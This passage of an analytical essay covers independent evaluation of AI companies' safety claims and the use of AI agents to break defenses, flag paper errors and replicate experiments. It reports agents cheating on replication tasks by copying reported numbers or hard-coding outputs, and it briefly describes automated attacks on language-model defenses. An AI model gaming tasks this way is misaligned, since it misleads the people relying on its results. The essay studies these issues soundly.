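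Stein-Perlman's criticism has stayed relevant longer than most because it concerns a general fault. He asked companies to explain why their test results imply safety, and that question still applies to the CB-2 finding more than a year later. A volunteer with limited time may do more good by showing that an argument fails in every system card than by finding a mistake in a single card.

### Salaried evaluators

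Salaried evaluators are paid whether or not a claim turns out to be false, so METR could publish two reviews that mostly agreed with Anthropic. A critic working for credit would have gained little from writing them. Readers now know that somebody competent examined the claims and where the arguments were weakest, a record that most academic defenses lack.

Salaried evaluators still care about reputation. People have little reason to trust METR when it agrees unless it is also willing to disagree, and its third review is good evidence that it is. Evaluators who compete for a reputation for rigor also have a motive to find one another's mistakes. Redwood criticised METR as well as the companies, pointing out that METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* also relies on claims that current tests are reliable.

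Evaluators can also have a reason to hold back criticism. An evaluator who offends a company may not see its next unredacted report, while a critic who works from public documents can still read the next system card. In the earlier formula for a critic's payoff, an evaluator's salary covers the cost of the work, but losing access increases *r*. METR's harsh review shows that evaluators can still criticize a company despite this risk, though one example can't show how often they soften their criticism.

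Evaluators may also have helped build the tests they would have to criticise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, helped develop several of the tests that Anthropic uses for its lower weapons threshold. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that the nonprofit's AI team tripled in size in 2025. This growth is encouraging because few people know enough about both biology and AI to do this work. But if the same small group designs the tests, runs them and reviews the results, its members could all overlook the same weakness.

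Companies respond to criticism from paid evaluators, and to public pressure more generally. OpenAI withdrew its threat to former employees' equity within a week of the first press report. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the staff survey. By September 2026, Anthropic was also supporting its claim about AI research with a test score and a stated target, and was asking whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress. These changes address some of METR's complaints about the February report, although Anthropic may have made them for its own reasons.

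In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against its intentions from "very low" to "low". It did so because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because anyone had refuted its earlier estimate. METR had warned in March that Anthropic's tests could be missing misbehavior, and that warning now looks sensible, though METR had also agreed that the risk was very low.

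More outside scrutiny may be coming. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Illinois is due to introduce audits in 2028. People with inside access might notice when filters are off, which readers of a system card could not. How much the public learns will depend on whether they can publish their findings without the company's consent. METR wants future agreements to let a developer remove sensitive details from a review but not block all of it.

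## What changes when AI systems can do the refuting?

Much of the work of refuting a claim is mechanical, such as getting someone else's code to run or comparing a table with the text. AI agents (language models that can write and run programs over many steps) already do some of this work for a few dollars per attempt. They do best when a computer can score the result, and much worse when somebody has to judge whether an objection matters.

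### Breaking defenses automatically

Carlini, Tramèr and three colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language models can break published defenses, the work that earned Carlini his reputation. An agent receives the code of a defense for image classifiers and 1,000 pictures, which it may alter within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 implementations taken from researchers' published code. Another 24 come from a self-study course, and Google had rewritten these to make them easy to analyze.

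| Agent | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows date from March 2025, when an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74. The other two come from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* that appeared at ICML that summer.

Old and messy code explains much of the gap between exercises and real defenses. In March, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. These failed attacks are almost no evidence that the defenses work. Carlini's group also warns against treating a successful attack as a definitive break, since the group may have run some defenses in a simplified form or with poor settings.

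Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on this benchmark, so it can't show how well current agents would do. Results on language model defenses suggest that agents have improved. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that beat the existing ones, and argues that such automated testing should be the minimum for evaluating a defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) re-tested ten published defenses against hidden instructions on five models, and found that benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks often overstate how well such defenses work.

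Claims that a defense stops attacks are unusually well suited to automated refutation because a short program can confirm that an attack succeeded. For most other claims, a person still has to decide whether the AI system has found a real flaw.

### Searching papers for errors

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR. They looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as an invalid step in a proof. Their program flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54% of the flags, written explanations for 31%, tables and figures for 9%, and cross-references for 5%.

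The researchers then checked 316 flags from 60 papers themselves and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They judged 86 of the mistakes potentially serious enough to affect a paper's results or mislead a typical reader. Someone using the program would read nearly four flags for each potentially serious mistake. The ratio is probably worse for ordinary papers, because the researchers chose the 60 from papers where the program had already flagged something serious. To estimate how much the program missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60%.

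One confirmed mistake was in a 2018 ICLR paper, which gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* appears to contain a similar mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 of the 51 real defenses according to the text, but 9 according to the caption of a graph.

Bianchi and colleagues told their program to ignore experimental design, since people can reasonably disagree about it. The program would therefore have missed the badly tuned optimizer and the disputed assumption behind model collapse. Many of the most valuable refutations concern such choices.

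Different models also miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check system cards this way, because Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the companies' reports was that they left out the reasoning. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate when a critic pools the output of several systems.

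How a critic words the request also matters. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one model's detection rate rose from under 20% to 25% when it was instructed to verify the manuscript. Neither of the study's two models, both now old, ever detected a sentence that reversed the direction of a trend.

### Replicating papers automatically

AI agents are worse at repeating experiments than at reading about them. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one central number from each. When the code, data and trained model had been released, the best agent reproduced 41% of the papers. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code.

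These rates may understate what AI agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues tested none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and ran each agent only once per paper. In failed attempts, the agents used 29% of their computing allowance on average. Most gave up early, so a shortage of computing was not the main obstacle. Their most common mistake was to write out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

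A failed replication by such an agent is weak evidence against the original paper. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers are unsound and that an agent never reproduces an unsound one. If it reproduces 41 papers, it fails on 59, of which 20 (34%) are unsound. If it reproduces only 15, it fails on 85, of which 24% are unsound, only slightly more than the 20% among all the papers. An agent that reproduced 72 of the 80 sound papers would fail on only 28, and 71% of those would be unsound. Successful replications are already more informative, provided that somebody has checked that the agent ran the experiment.

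That check is necessary because agents sometimes cheat. Salunkhe and colleagues gave zero to any run in which the agent had merely copied the paper's number. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a small model called Faraday to direct GPT-5.5 in recreating figures from well-known papers. They report that Faraday was better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 alone at implementing the paper's method instead of hard-coding the output. Each agent had an hour and a seventh of one graphics processor, so it often had to run a smaller version of the experiment. The original result may still be right even if the smaller version gives a different one.

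Choosing an experiment that would settle a question is harder still. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. Each agent had six days and $3,000 in model credits, but could not see the original paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors graded the resulting papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rejected both.

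This was original research, not replication, but the agents made a mistake that matters for refutation. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented these as substantial findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A critic who made the same leap about a published claim would be announcing a refutation that the evidence did not support.

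The agents also got AI reviews of their drafts. These reviews included many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. The agents' own review program never accepted a draft, but it may simply reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

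### Effects on credit

When AI systems make checking easier, dull papers and system cards should become worth a critic's time. This has begun to happen for academic papers. Bianchi and colleagues drew their 2,500 papers at random, and no critic working for credit would read that many obscure papers by hand. For system cards, it is still a prediction. When the effort of checking was set to zero in the earlier payoff formula, a little-read system card became only barely worth checking.

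Failed attempts to refute a claim have already become easier to record, because an agent leaves a log automatically, whereas a person has to decide to write up the failure. Salunkhe and colleagues put their run logs online, even though more than 300 of the 400 runs did not reproduce the result. How much readers can learn from such logs depends on how good the agent is. Suppose 10 of 100 image defenses are sound and an agent breaks 37 of the 90 unsound ones. Of the 63 that remain, 10 are sound, so surviving the agent's attack raises the probability that a defense is sound from 10% to about 16%.

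The credit for each refutation will probably fall as AI agents produce more of them. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers already do not typically regard breaking one defense as a "research contribution", and published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. If anyone can break a defense for $4, a critic may need to show something that an agent would have missed. Nobody seems to have measured whether automation has changed citations or prizes for critics.

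Some credit is moving from critics to the people who build the tools. The studies by Bianchi's and Salunkhe's groups are mainly about a program or a benchmark, and use the mistakes in individual papers as data. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrase the flawed passages they use as examples and identify the papers only by conference, year and topic. This spares the authors embarrassment, but however easy a mistake is to find, people reading the flawed paper won't know about it unless someone is willing to name the paper.

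NeurIPS's new reproducibility track invites work on automated replication. It may encourage people to report replication results for named papers, including confirmations, which AI agents could produce in large numbers.

When AI systems can do the refuting, checking their accusations becomes the expensive part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents check 1,000 claims at $3 each, and 100 of the claims are false. The agents catch 60 of the false claims and wrongly accuse 90 of the 900 sound ones, for a total of 150 accusations. If an expert needs $500 worth of time to examine each accusation, the agents cost $3,000 and the experts $75,000, or $1,300 per genuine refutation. Making the agents free would reduce this only to $1,250, whereas halving the false accusations would reduce it to $925.

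A critic who publishes all 150 without checking them saves $75,000 and leaves the checking to the accused authors and their readers. Lawsen's reply to Apple was an unchecked refutation that spread widely.

People who run these projects already put a lot of money and work into verification. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 each time they ranked three or six replication attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge re-verified every claimed falsification. That is feasible for one contest, but conferences already lack qualified reviewers. Unless conferences give credit for careful verification, automation may produce many more accusations without many more trustworthy refutations.

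### Access, vague claims and legal risk

An agent can't test an unreleased model or read an unreleased dataset. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers whose materials were unavailable, which came to about 5% of those they verified, and papers that depended on another company's paid service. The problem is much worse for claims by frontier developers. Even an agent that could do a biologist's work would lack the unpublished material behind Anthropic's weapons finding.

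Automated refutation also needs a definite claim. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose a number in advance and specified how close the agent had to get to it. InstaHide's privacy claim and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold both lack such a standard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that security problems have become less clearly defined as researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. An agent can usefully point out that a claim is vague, but it can't refute the claim until somebody has said what would count as failure.

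The person who runs the agent still faces legal risk and could lose their account. Automation may increase both risks, because sending thousands of test prompts looks more like an attack than typing a few. Once refuting a claim takes almost no time or money, critics are deterred mostly by the fear of a ban or a lawsuit.

### When the checking model belongs to the company being checked

Many critics would use a frontier developer's model to check a frontier developer's claims. If the same company made both the model and the claims, it has an interest in the result and controls how the model behaves. It could train the model, deliberately or not, to accept the company's usual arguments too readily. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a lenient review looks much like an honest review of a sound document.

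The company can also decide what the model may be used for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes safeguards that redirect requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model. Such safeguards might also affect critics, because checking a claim about how a company trained its model can involve much the same work as training one. Anthropic has given no sign that it wants to hinder critics.

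Using a rival's model replaces one conflict of interest with another, since the rival may gain if the claim looks false. Critics can reduce this problem by using models from several companies, which Litvak's results suggest would also catch more errors. They can also run an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download, on their own computers. Salunkhe and colleagues did this with three of their four agents, including the strongest, so no developer could have withdrawn those models halfway through the study.

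A critic could test for favoritism by planting the same errors in one company's system card and in a rival's, then comparing how many the model catches in each. The test would cost little, but it would miss any bias that affects only errors subtler than the planted ones.
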